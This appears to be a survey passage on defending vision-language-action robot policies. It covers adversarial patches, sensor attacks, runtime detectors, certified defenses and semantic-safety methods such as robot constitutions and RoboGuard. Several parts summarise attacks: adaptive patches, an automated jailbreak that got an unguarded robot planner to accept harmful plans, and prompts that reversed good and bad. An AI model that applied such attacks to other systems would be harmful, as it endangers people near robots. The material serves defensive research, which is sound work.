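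A policy's attention normally concentrates on the gripper and the target, but patches disrupt this. In one of Tae and Lee's tests, the region under the patch received 1.7% of the attention linked to the word "bowl" without the patch and about 30% with it.

Yin and Zhang therefore train the attention as well as the features. They start with two copies of the policy, a frozen "teacher" that receives clean images and a "student" that receives the same images with a patch. As in Xu and colleagues' method, only the student's visual encoder changes. The loss has four parts:

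L = 0.5 L_feature + 1.0 L_attention + 0.3 L_geometry + 0.3 L_time

The feature term keeps the student's features pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. The attention term penalizes any difference in how the two copies spread their attention over the image when choosing an action. The geometry term preserves the relations between features in the regions that matter for the instruction. The last term compares how attention shifts over four successive images, because a policy shown a patch tends to keep its attention on it.

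In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's average success under Yin and Zhang's own patch from zero to 74.1%, close to the trained model's 76.7% without a patch. Most of the gain came from the attention term. Without it, success under the patch was only 12.5%, while leaving out the time term lowered success by less than three points.

The physical test had 2,000 trials, 500 in each of four conditions. The undefended policy succeeded in 71.6% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with one. Under the patch, a policy with Xu and colleagues' defense succeeded in 40.6% of trials. One with attention training succeeded in 67.4%, which recovered nearly all the performance lost to that patch. Random variation in 500 trials is about four points either way, so the 67.4% result is hard to distinguish from the undefended policy's 71.6% without a patch.

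In the physical trials, the defended policy seems to have faced the same printed patch as the undefended one, so the trials don't show how a patch designed against the defense would affect a real arm. Yin and Zhang also didn't run the defended policy on the physical arm without a patch, so any loss of ordinary skill there is unknown. In some of the remaining failures, the arm completely blocked the camera's view of the target, and training can't restore an object that isn't in the image.

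A closely related method without the time term gave similar results. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.4% average success in simulation. On three physical tasks with a printed patch, the method raised average success from 23.0% to 65.0%. The two papers share authors and much of their method, so the second adds less support than an independent study would. They also report the same 87.5% failure rate for the version without attention training, although one measured it on a single LIBERO suite and the other presents it beside averages over all four. Another laboratory should repeat the work before anyone relies on the exact figures.

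### Reusing a defense on other tasks

A company may have dozens of policies, each specialized for one job, and adversarial fine-tuning takes many thousands of steps for each policy. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a defense trained on a few tasks could be copied to the policies for other tasks.

They begin with a policy whose encoder has weights θ, and apply Xu and colleagues' training to get a robust encoder with weights θ_R. The difference, Δ = θ_R − θ, is the change that the defense made to the weights. They then add Δ to the encoder of a policy for a different task, without exposing that policy to any patches. This works only if both encoders have the same structure and started from the same weights, since otherwise the numbers in Δ wouldn't correspond to the same parts of the network.

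With patches in both cameras, an undefended OpenVLA-OFT completed 22.2% of the tasks in the suite that varies goals and 10.0% of the multi-step tasks. Adding the changes learned on one other suite raised these rates to 87.2% and 68.6%.

Simply averaging the changes from two suites worked worse than using the better of the two alone. The two sets of changes had almost unrelated directions, so their average was shorter than either. The average of two equally long arrows at right angles, for example, is only 71% as long as each. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the average by 1.35, which restored the typical length of the originals. Success rose to 95.4% and 79.4%, compared with 96.2% and 85.2% for policies that had trained against patches on their own tasks. Multiplying by 2 gave lower success than leaving the average unscaled.

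The researchers tested four tasks on a physical PiPER arm running π0, with 100 trials for each task and condition. The undefended policy succeeded in 68.0% of trials on clean scenes and 20.3% with a printed patch. The copied defense raised success with the patch to 45.8%, compared with 48.5% for training on the task itself. The copied defense kept most of the benefit of training on the task, but the robot still failed more than half of its attempts with the patch.

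Zhang and colleagues' results make the approach more practical for a large fleet, but a weakness in the original defense may spread to every policy that receives a copy of it.

### Attackers who know about the defense

A defense can appear strong only because the attacker designed the patch for the undefended policy. An adaptive attack avoids this problem by using a new patch designed against the defended policy. Zhang and colleagues ran such an attack, putting as much effort into the new patches as had gone into the original ones. The table gives OpenVLA-OFT's success rates in simulation, with patches in both camera views.

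| Tasks | Defense | No patch | Old patch | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Different goals | Trained on these tasks | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Different goals | Copied from other tasks | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Several steps | None | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Several steps | Trained on these tasks | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Several steps | Copied from other tasks | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

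The defense held up well on the shorter tasks. On the longer ones it lost about half of its apparent success, but still did several times better than no defense. Testing with only the old patches would have made the policy seem nearly safe from patches.

Changing the attacker's method did more damage. Zhang and colleagues also used a patch that draws the policy's attention to attack OpenVLA trained with Xu and colleagues' defense. Success was 2.8% on the tasks with different goals and 1.0% on those with several steps, compared with 60.4% and 27.6% against the kind of patch it had trained on. With attention training, success against the attention-drawing patch was 73.0% and 43.2%. The copied versions had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as the originals, so copying did not broaden the protection.

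The simulation results for the attention-based defenses from Yin and Zhang and from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* also come from patches that the researchers redesigned against the defended model. But each team designed both the attack and the defense, and optimized the new patch for the same goal that the defense had been trained against. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* lists adaptive attacks by outsiders as future work. None of these defense papers tests Tae and Lee's patch, the obvious next challenge because it did so much damage to π0 and π0.5.

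The risk from these patches depends partly on what an attacker can find out about the model. Tae and Lee needed access to the model's weights, and their patches carried over poorly to other models. A patch for π0 broke 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, and one for π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps, but many developers adapt a published model to their own tasks. Xu and colleagues designed patches using only the published base models and tested them on adapted versions. Failure rates rose by about 50 percentage points for OpenVLA, 27 for OpenVLA-OFT and 9 for π0, so keeping the final weights secret protects some policies much better than others.

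### Noise, dead pixels and badly worded requests

Most robots will encounter a faulty camera long before an attacker. Guo and colleagues trained π0 to handle a wide range of such problems with a method also called RobustVLA. The method disturbs the camera images and instructions during training and teaches the policy to produce the same actions as it would without the disturbance. It also adds small errors to the demonstrated actions, choosing the errors that the policy handles worst.

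With so many disturbances, the method has to decide which one to practice next. It treats this as a gambler's choice among slot machines and picks the disturbance with the highest score:

score = r + c√(ln n / m)

Here r measures how much the disturbance has been raising the policy's training loss, n is the number of training steps so far, and m is how often the method has picked that disturbance. The constant c sets how much weight rarely practiced disturbances get. Training therefore concentrates on whatever hurts the policy most, but returns now and then to the others. Average success across the 17 disturbances was 62.6% for the original π0 and 76.6% for RobustVLA. The choice of disturbances turned out to be important, because a version trained on randomly chosen input disturbances got 61.8%, slightly worse than no extra training.

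The table averages Guo and colleagues' results by what they disturbed.

| What they disturbed | Examples | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images (6 types) | Dead pixels, blur, rotation | 62.6% | 90.0% |
| Instructions (3 types) | Rewording, distracting text | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| Surroundings (3 types) | Extra objects, lighting, external force | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| The robot's own actions (5 types) | Random noise, a constant offset | 44.5% | 53.3% |

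The gains for images are large, with success under dead pixels rising from 20.8% to 93.8%. However, the image tests do not include a moved camera. Rotating or shifting a picture is easier to handle than moving the camera, because the picture still shows the same sides of the same objects.

The last row counts against the view that safety should start with perception. Noise in the actions was the most harmful disturbance both before and after training. Under Gaussian action noise, success rose only from 31.4% to 36.0%. A worn motor or a badly calibrated joint causes errors after the policy has interpreted the scene, so even a perfect reading of the image wouldn't prevent them.

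Guo and colleagues also tested four tasks on a physical arm, with disturbances of all four kinds. After 25 demonstrations per task, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 points higher than π0's. More data narrowed the gap. On one task, π0 went from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA went from 92.5% to 95.0%. The researchers left out external forces to avoid damaging the robot, and they disturbed the images with the same methods as in simulation.

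It is less clear how much such training helps with new disturbances. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained policies on progressively harsher disturbances and then again on clean data. They kept some of the 28 kinds of disturbance out of training to test whether the benefit would carry over. OpenVLA's average success rose from 44.9% to 55.8% on the unfamiliar text disturbances but barely changed on the unfamiliar image disturbances, going from 68.56% to 68.63%.

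Xie and colleagues also compared their method, STRONG-VLA, with RobustVLA under matched conditions. With random noise in the image, OpenVLA's success rate was 60.9% with RobustVLA and 1.0% with STRONG-VLA. With changed colors, it was 38.1% with RobustVLA and 69.3% with STRONG-VLA. Xie and colleagues think RobustVLA did better on noise because it used stronger noise in training. The buyer of a "robust" policy would therefore need to know which disturbances it trained on, how strong they were, and whether the robot's workplace has others.

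## The case for detecting and repairing disturbed images

A policy trained on disturbed images gives no warning when it encounters a disturbance that its training didn't cover. Some researchers therefore leave the policy unchanged and add software that checks the images while the robot runs. The software can repair a disturbed image or raise an alarm. An engineer can add it to another company's model without retraining the model. The software does require extra computing while the robot works.

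*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) divides defenses against patches into empirical ones, which researchers can judge only by testing, and certified ones, which come with a proof. Most of the defenses for VLAs are empirical.

### Covering up a patch

Purification removes a disturbance from an image before the policy uses it. The software looks for a suspicious region and covers it with gray, blurs it, or fills it in from the surrounding pixels. The policy then runs on the repaired image. Finding the right region is hard because the gripper and the object it is reaching for also attract the policy's attention, as a patch does. Covering them would make the robot fail even when there is no attack.

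*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's joint angles and the policy's own reactions to locate possible patches. It averages the policy's attention over time, because a patch tends to hold attention steadily. It then uses the joint angles to calculate where the arm and gripper appear in the image, and multiplies the score of each part of the image by e^(−G), where G is 0 for background and 1 for a part that the arm covers. The arm therefore keeps only 37% of its score. Up to five of the highest-scoring regions become suspects.

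The software tries nine repairs on each suspect and runs the policy on the results. It prefers the repair with the highest value of

J = r + 0.3ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

Here r is the share of the region's attention that the repair removes, ΔH is how much more certain the policy becomes about its next action, and s is a constant measured on normal images. If a region's attention drops from 30% of the total to 6%, r is 0.8. The second term is always smaller than 0.3, so attention matters most. As a safeguard, repairing the same region in a different way must leave the policy's attention to the rest of the scene nearly the same. If no repair passes, the policy gets the original image. Otherwise the software normally keeps the repair for 20 control steps and then searches again.

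Zhu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on 40 LIBERO tasks, using a patch that pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones. The undefended policy succeeded 68.75% of the time without the patch and failed every time with it. RECLAIM raised success under attack to 52.92%, compared with 40.83% for PAD, an earlier purifier designed for image recognition. Against three other kinds of patch, RECLAIM succeeded between 38% and 55% of the time. Comparing the repairs was essential, because a version that grayed out every suspect area succeeded only 7% of the time.

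The repairs can also damage a good image. On tasks with several steps, success without a patch fell from 50% to 30%. That is only four attempts out of 20, but success also fell by 25 points in two larger tests with harmless patches, so the loss is probably real.

Speed is a bigger problem for a physical robot. RECLAIM takes 549 milliseconds per control step on average, about twice as long as the policy alone. Most steps take the usual quarter of a second, but each full search takes 5.9 seconds. During a search, a real arm would have to stop or keep following old instructions.

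RECLAIM helped a second model, NORA, much less, raising its success rate under attack from 37% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* that purifiers can create a false sense of security unless researchers test them with adaptive attacks, but Zhu and colleagues report no such test. An attacker who knew the method could try placing the patch beside the arm, where the software discounts attention.

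### Comparing the image with the joints

A robot's joint sensors can measure where its arm is without a camera. If the camera image implies that the arm is somewhere else, something is wrong with the image, the camera or the sensors. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) based a defense on this comparison in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*.

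The joint angles, the manufacturer's 3D model of the arm and the camera's calibrated position determine where the wrist and gripper should appear. To find where the policy's visual encoder places them, the researchers first recorded how the encoder's features for the arm differ from its features for the background, using 1,000 ordinary images per LIBERO suite. Their software divides each new image into small squares and gives every square a weight w according to how arm-like its features are. The weights add up to 1. The mismatch is

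D = √(Σ w_k d_k²)

where d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the arm should be. If all the weight lies on the arm, D is zero. If a patch draws a fifth of the weight to a spot 10 squares away, D is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5 squares.

The check is well suited to detecting patches that work across many tasks. Such patches have to disturb something the tasks have in common, and Wang and colleagues found that this is often the robot's arm. Some patches produce features resembling a second robot's arm, while others suppress the features of the real one.

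The researchers set the alarm threshold without any attacked images. They put random noise patches on clean images and chose a threshold at which at most 5% of the patched images raised an alarm. The check then caught 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images, respectively. Those rates are low, but at one check per second, 1.7% would come to about 61 false alarms an hour.

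After an alarm, the software finds the squares that contribute most to the mismatch, leaves out those the arm covers, and blocks the encoder's attention to the others one by one until D falls below the threshold. Against a patch made by the same method as the main patch in the RECLAIM tests, OpenVLA's average success rose from zero to 64%. Without a patch, it stayed at 68%. This looks better than RECLAIM's result, but the comparison is rough because each team prepared its own patches.

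The policy controlled a physical arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. The defense detected the attack in all 20 patched trials, and the robot completed the task in 16 of them.

Wang and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks. In the first, the patch had to mislead the policy while leaving the arm's features nearly unchanged. In the second, the attacker knew the formula for D and designed the patch to keep it low. In both attacks, patches that did a lot of damage were easy to detect, and those that escaped detection did little more damage than random noise. These tests provide better evidence than most perception-side defenses have, but the team that built the defense also designed both attacks and tested them only with OpenVLA on one LIBERO suite.

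The check can't catch every attack. A patch could make a cup seem 10 cm to the left of where it is without changing how the arm appears. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point out that such an attack may require detailed knowledge of the task. This requirement would protect a household robot with varied chores better than a factory robot that does the same job all day, because an attacker can easily learn the factory robot's task.

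The method may more commonly be used to detect accidents. If someone bumps the camera, the arm no longer appears where the old calibration predicts. Given one normal image and one from a camera turned by 5 degrees, the check rated the second as more suspicious about 95% of the time. For a 3-degree turn, it did so 85 to 88% of the time. Detecting a moved camera could be valuable because camera movement was among the most damaging ordinary changes in Fei and colleagues' tests.

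### Proving that a small patch can't matter

Testing can't rule out a more effective patch. A certified defense aims to prove that no patch below a certain size can change the result, whatever is printed on it. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts PatchCleanser, a 2022 method for programs that name the object in an image.

PatchCleanser hides part of the image behind an opaque square called a mask, and repeats this with the mask in many overlapping positions. If the mask is 75 pixels wide and moves 38 pixels at a time, at least one position completely hides any patch up to 75 − 38 + 1 = 38 pixels wide. Suppose that without a patch, the program would correctly answer "cup" under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides it still gives "cup" whichever second mask is added. A mask that leaves the patch visible may give a wrong answer, but that answer changes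 to "cup" when the hiding mask is added. The right answer is therefore the only one that stays the same under every second mask.

This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a robot. A policy outputs continuous values, so its outputs under two different masks almost never match exactly. They might be speeds of 0.30 and 0.31 m/s, and the engineer has to decide how large a difference to allow. The robot's actions also change what its camera sees next, so a proof about one image doesn't cover the positions the arm reaches later. If an attacker can shift each action chunk by 2 mm in the same direction, 50 chunks will move the gripper 10 cm off course unless the policy corrects the drift.

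Lu and colleagues deal with the first problem by setting a tolerance for each pair of masks, based on how much that pair changes the action in normal use. Their system, CertVLA, masks an image once and accepts the resulting action only if it stays within the pair's tolerance whichever second mask is added. One of those second masks hides the patch, so the accepted action must be close to one that the patch could not have influenced. CertVLA repeats the test at every decision and certifies a run only if every test passes.

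The certificate guarantees that the robot's actions stay close to those it would take without the patch, but not that it completes the task. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues have to assume that any run whose actions stay this close will succeed. Whether this is true depends on the policy and the task, and can't be determined from the masks. The certificate also doesn't show that the actions are safe, since the policy could knock over a glass even when the image is clean.

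The chosen tolerance allows up to half of ordinary, unattacked runs to go uncertified. Certifying more runs would require a looser tolerance, which would weaken the guarantee. The table shows average results in simulation with a patch in view.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
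| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |

The results were much weaker in the physical test. π0.5 completed 9 of 10 trials without a patch and 4 of 10 with one. CertVLA raised the number completed with a patch to 6, but only 3 of those 6 runs were certified.

The method also needs a lot of computing. The policy has to run at least 65 times to certify a single decision with an 8 by 8 grid of masks, one of the arrangements Lu and colleagues tested. The size limit is another practical difficulty because it applies to the patch's size in the image. A sticker within the limit when seen from across the table can exceed it once a wrist camera gets close.

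### Images unlike those in training

Anomaly detectors look for any image that differs from what the policy normally receives, whether the cause is an attacker or a dirty lens. *VLA-FAIL* does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of features is relative to their normal variation. For a single feature, it squares the difference from the average and divides by the variance. If a feature averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 scores 16. If the standard deviation were 2, the same value would score 1.

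A policy can succeed on an unusual image and fail on an ordinary one. On real robots, the distance score's ability to predict failures varied widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 1.00 on a kitchen task with the X-VLA model but 0.58 on a task with cups and π0.5. *VLA-FAIL* therefore combines it with a test of whether successive action chunks agree. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) also read π0.5's internal activity and found that simple probes matched or beat monitors that need a separate vision-language model.

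Detectors that look only at the image can miss a disturbance that looks natural. Wang and colleagues tested five of them against their joint check on OpenVLA. Each figure is the probability that a detector rates an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column covers an attack that adds a realistic second robot arm to the image.

| Detector | What it looks for | Adversarial patch | Second arm |
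|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN | Features far from those of clean images | 0.952 | 0.781 |
| Feature Squeezing | Outputs that change when the image is altered slightly | 0.921 | 0.533 |
| ARMOR | Unusual concentrations of attention | 0.829 | 0.509 |
| Jedi | Regions with unusually random detail | 0.951 | 0.501 |
| LGS | Regions with many sharp changes in brightness | 0.752 | 0.502 |
| Joint check | An arm in the wrong place | 0.998 | 0.974 |

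Deep kNN did as well as the joint check against patches designed for π0, which look stranger than those for OpenVLA. It again did much worse than the joint check against the second arm. A picture of a robot arm looks ordinary in itself, but the joint readings show that the arm is in the wrong place.

### Extra cameras and attacks on sensors

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor directly. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference with the camera's data connection, and ultrasound that disrupts the camera's image stabilizer and blurs the picture. Unlike a printed patch, these attacks leave nothing in the scene, and the attacker can switch them on and off.

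In simulation, extra cameras seemed to help. Under medium-strength ultrasound blur, OpenVLA, which uses one camera, almost never succeeded, while π0, which uses several, still completed 89% of its tasks on average. But the models differ in other ways, and the researchers suggest that π0 may have memorized how scenes, instructions and actions go together.

The advantage largely disappeared on a physical Franka arm with two cameras. In 22 of the 24 combinations of four models and six camera attacks, the robot completed at most one of its 10 attempts. Only π0 did better, succeeding 6 times under one kind of electromagnetic interference and 3 times under colored laser stripes. The attacks also made the arm drop objects, grasp the wrong ones, move erratically and collide with its surroundings.

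Two cameras of the same type offer limited protection because the same signal may disturb both, which would be a common-cause failure. The policy also has to detect which image is bad, and its ordinary training doesn't teach it to compare them. Joint sensors are a better cross-check on a camera because light in the lens doesn't affect them. A laser scanner or depth sensor could check the positions of objects, which joint sensors can't measure, though some of these sensors are also vulnerable to lasers.

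Lu and colleagues tested only one defense, which was training on simulated attacks. It raised OpenVLA's success under medium ultrasound blur from 0.2% to 56.8% on one LIBERO suite, while success without an attack fell by about 3% on average across the models. But the trained OpenVLA averaged only 16% success across the four suites under interference that cut and wrongly joined the images. The tests used the same six kinds of attack as the training, and the researchers did not repeat them on the physical arm. A camera blinded by a laser should be easy to detect because so many of its pixels are saturated, but software can't recover what the camera failed to record.

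### What the robot should do after an alarm

Good detection doesn't guarantee a good repair. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found a feature inside π0.5 that became active when a patch appeared, and subtracted it whenever a detector raised an alarm. In tests where the patch appeared 10 times during each attempt, the detector caught 85% of the patched images and raised false alarms on under 1% of the clean ones. Yet success rose only from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without an attack. Even with perfect detection, when the researchers told the software exactly when the patch was present, success was only 29.2%. Subtracting the feature all the time reduced success without an attack to 35.2%.

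Even a perfect repair can come too late. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) exposed OpenVLA-OFT to an adversarial patch for five action chunks, or two seconds, and then removed it completely. The policy then finished only 36.2% of the multi-step tasks, compared with 95.7% after a random patch of the same size. To test whether the size of the errors alone explained this, they disturbed the actions by the same amount in random directions, and the policy still finished 89.9%. The adversarial patch had moved the arm into positions that the policy was unusually bad at recovering from.

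Acting sooner greatly improved task success. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the policy to recover while the patch was still visible. When it took over after one chunk, or 0.4 seconds, it completed 47.4% of the multi-step tasks in this test. When it took over after five chunks, it completed 20.5%. On the suite that varies goals, waiting five chunks instead of one reduced success from 88.1% to 39.3%. RECLAIM's full search alone takes longer than five chunks.

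These failures were mostly harmless in simulation, where the arm ran out of time and no object left the workspace. With a real arm, they could injure a person standing nearby. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 20 cm in 0.4 seconds and a meter in two seconds. A speed limit of 0.25 m/s would halve both distances and give a slow detector more time to work.

Once the alarm sounds, the robot needs a response that doesn't depend on the suspect image. A repaired image may still be wrong, and a control barrier function can't keep the arm away from an obstacle if it relies on the same camera to locate it. The controller should therefore act on the actuators. Using only the joint sensors, it can immediately lower the limits on speed and force, then bring the arm to a safe stop if the alarm continues. Slowing down first also makes frequent false alarms easier to tolerate, since 61 brief slowdowns an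 hour are less disruptive than 61 stops.

The best response may depend on what has gone wrong. A robot that has lost its grip on a cup needs a different response from one whose camera has failed. The runtime monitor VLA-TuG predicts whether a failure occurs and what type it is, so engineers can prepare a response for each type. If the prediction is unreliable, the robot still needs a default response that is safe for most types of failure. Holding still is often a good choice for an arm on a bench, but not if its gripper is pressing someone's hand against the table. In that case the motors have to yield, and the controller can detect the contact from the joint torques without waiting for a clear image.

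## The case for safety that takes account of context

A robot can see a bucket of bleach clearly, move slowly and avoid every collision, and still fill a kitchen with toxic gas by pouring ammonia into it. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that roboticists have to plan for many more harms of this kind as robots become more capable. Someone who asks a robot to "clean the kitchen" expects it to know which products must not be mixed, even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

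Sinha and colleagues sort the risks into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Contextual hazards depend on the situation as well as on the robot's motion. Semantic safety, which the researchers describe as a matter of "common-sense" constraints, falls into this category. Misalignment is behavior that people wouldn't want even though the user meant well, such as picking up a bag of chips so forcefully that the chips break. Adversarial actors misuse the robot or attack it.

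They see no clear line between physical and semantic safety. Hazards differ in how much judging them depends on context and in how long the harm takes to occur. The table compares a collision with some of their examples on both measures, with rough estimates of the delay.

| What the robot does | What makes it dangerous | When the harm comes |
|---|---|---|
| Swings its arm into someone | Positions and speeds | Immediately |
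| Hands over an uncut blueberry | The child is one year old and will probably eat it | Within minutes |
| Serves peanuts | The guest has an allergy | Within minutes or hours |
| Leaves a blanket on a space heater | The heater gets hot when someone turns it on | Perhaps the next day |

When the delay is long, the robot may get no warning. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an early mistake can stay hidden while every later step seems to go well. By the time the heater comes on, the robot has finished its task and left, so an emergency stop wouldn't help.

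### The same motion, safe and unsafe

A robot can hand a blueberry to an adult or to an infant with almost the same gripper movement. If the safe set is defined only by positions and speeds, a control barrier function can't allow one and forbid the other.

The engineer could add state variables for the person's age and whether the berry is whole, but the peanuts would then need one for allergies, and the heater one for what might happen tomorrow. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. A home with 300 objects has 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Nearly all are harmless, and a general rule such as "keep liquids away from electronics" covers many pairs at once. But someone still has to think of each rule, and the robot has to work out what counts as electronics.

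Accurate perception doesn't solve the problem either. If the policy would mix bleach and ammonia even when it sees both bottles clearly, a perfect perception-side defense won't prevent the mistake. Some important facts, such as the guest's allergy, don't appear in the image. Sinha and colleagues add that a robot without a sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk before serving it.

Both of the other approaches therefore leave a real gap. Whether anything can fill it depends on how well the proposed remedies work.

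### Rules in ordinary language

One remedy is to write safety rules in plain language and have a large model apply them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of such rules a robot constitution. The software puts the constitution at the start of the model's prompt, followed by a question about whether an instruction would violate it.

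The Google DeepMind team tested this with a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. For some questions, they started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the picture to show it. The first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene. Other questions came from injury reports by US hospital emergency departments. The score is the share of yes-or-no answers that agree with people's judgements, so guessing gets about 50%.

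Models also wrote most of the constitutions. To improve a rule, a model generated a case in which obeying it would have a bad result, then amended the rule. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, so it could stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm.

In some tests, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. The table gives the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

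| Rules in the prompt | Normal prompt | Prompt that reverses good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With the normal prompt, even the best constitution added only about four points. The rules helped much more when the prompt corrupted the model's values. Sermanet and colleagues think this is because a specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, requires no judgement about what is good. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model without rules, which had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. The longest constitution was about 300,000 characters long, too long to read before each action.

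Newer models may score higher, but some mistakes come from the rules themselves. In a live demonstration, the model rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues say that no perfect constitution exists and that their constitutions are not meant for uses that require safety guarantees. The benchmark also tests only judgement, and a separate VLA may still carry out an instruction that the model correctly identifies as dangerous.

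### Checking a plan before the robot moves

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which connects the judgement to the robot's actions. It is designed for robots whose language model plans with commands such as "go to region 3". The designer writes a few general rules in advance. In the tests, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.

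While the robot works, a second language model receives the rules and a map that lists nearby places, people and objects. It never receives the user's instructions, which makes it harder to jailbreak. It reasons about each rule step by step and translates it into temporal logic, the formal language that engineers also use for shields. The software then joins the results into a single specification:

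φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Here each φ is one constraint and ∧ means "and". If someone is standing in region 3, for example, one constraint might be "never go to region 3". The software turns φ_safe into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies φ_safe.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies φ_safe, but not that φ_safe forbids the right things. Whether it does still depends on the second model's judgement.

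The tests covered seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander, with ten wordings of each. In simulation, an automated jailbreak made the unprotected robot accept a harmful plan in 92.3% of trials. With RoboGuard, the rate fell to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could read RoboGuard's map and constraints and adapt the prompt to them. On a physical wheeled robot, the jailbreak worked in every trial without RoboGuard and in none with it.

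Removing RoboGuard's step-by-step reasoning raised the attacker's success rate in one set of simulated offices from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard allowed every safe request, but the researchers tried only ten kinds, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

The remaining failures occurred when the second model left out a constraint. For example, it might have to recognize that a hammer can also be a weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it can't write a constraint about a person missing from the map. In principle it could check the steps that π0.7's high-level policy writes in words, but not the joint movements that follow.

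### A limit on violations during training

Training can build some of this judgement into the policy itself. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used constrained reinforcement learning on a simulated mobile robot that had to find and pick up objects. Training sought to limit the number of violations, such as damaging fragile items near the target, knocking a knife off an edge or touching an active stovetop.

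Let J_r be the expected reward of a policy π, J_c its expected total cost, and b the highest cost allowed. For one type of violation, training looks for the policy that solves

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of −J_r(π) + λ(J_c(π) − b)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes violations. Training raises λ while the cost is above b, and λ can fall once the cost is below b, so an engineer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty should be.

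SafeVLA cut the total safety-violation score across three kinds of task by about 84% compared with FLaRe, an earlier method that trained for task success alone. Success rose slightly on all three. On the hardest, finding an object in another room and picking it up, the violation score fell from 43.4 to 8.1.

That is a large improvement, but 8.1 is still far from zero, and the limit applies only to the average. If b is 2, a policy that has no violations in nine runs and 20 in the tenth meets the limit exactly. Limiting the average is a poor way to control a hazard like mixing bleach and ammonia, where one mistake is enough to cause harm.

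*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to reduce the remaining violations by learning an approximate reachability value from camera images. Training rewards task progress in states that seem safe and recovery near unsafe states. The paper reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. But the method's safety scores come from a vision-language model, so training may also miss hazards that the model overlooks.

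### Finishing safely and refusing dangerous requests

Most of these tests use different robots and tasks. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends LIBERO to compare models on one set of 75 tasks. Four of its five suites test physical skills, namely grasping objects safely, working with a person, avoiding clutter, and avoiding a hand that is holding something. An attempt succeeds only if the robot finishes the task without breaking a safety constraint.

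The researchers trained eight VLAs on up to 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. π0.5 did best overall, with success rates from 35% to 89% depending on the suite and difficulty. OpenVLA never got above 22%.

Many failures involved no collision. On the easiest clutter tasks, π0.5 succeeded 58.0% of the time and collided 2.7% of the time. Cui and colleagues found that models often hesitated until time ran out, or made a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong object. A collision filter would allow that grasp, which is harmless if the object is a bowl but could be dangerous if it is a bottle of ammonia.

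The fifth suite measures how often a model refuses a dangerous instruction paired with a picture. Cui and colleagues tested two models built for reasoning about robot tasks. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap in their meaning. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% and 36%, respectively. The instructions with subtle traps most resemble the request to clean the kitchen.

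These percentages are rough because each level has only five tasks. The refusal rate also leaves out harmless instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

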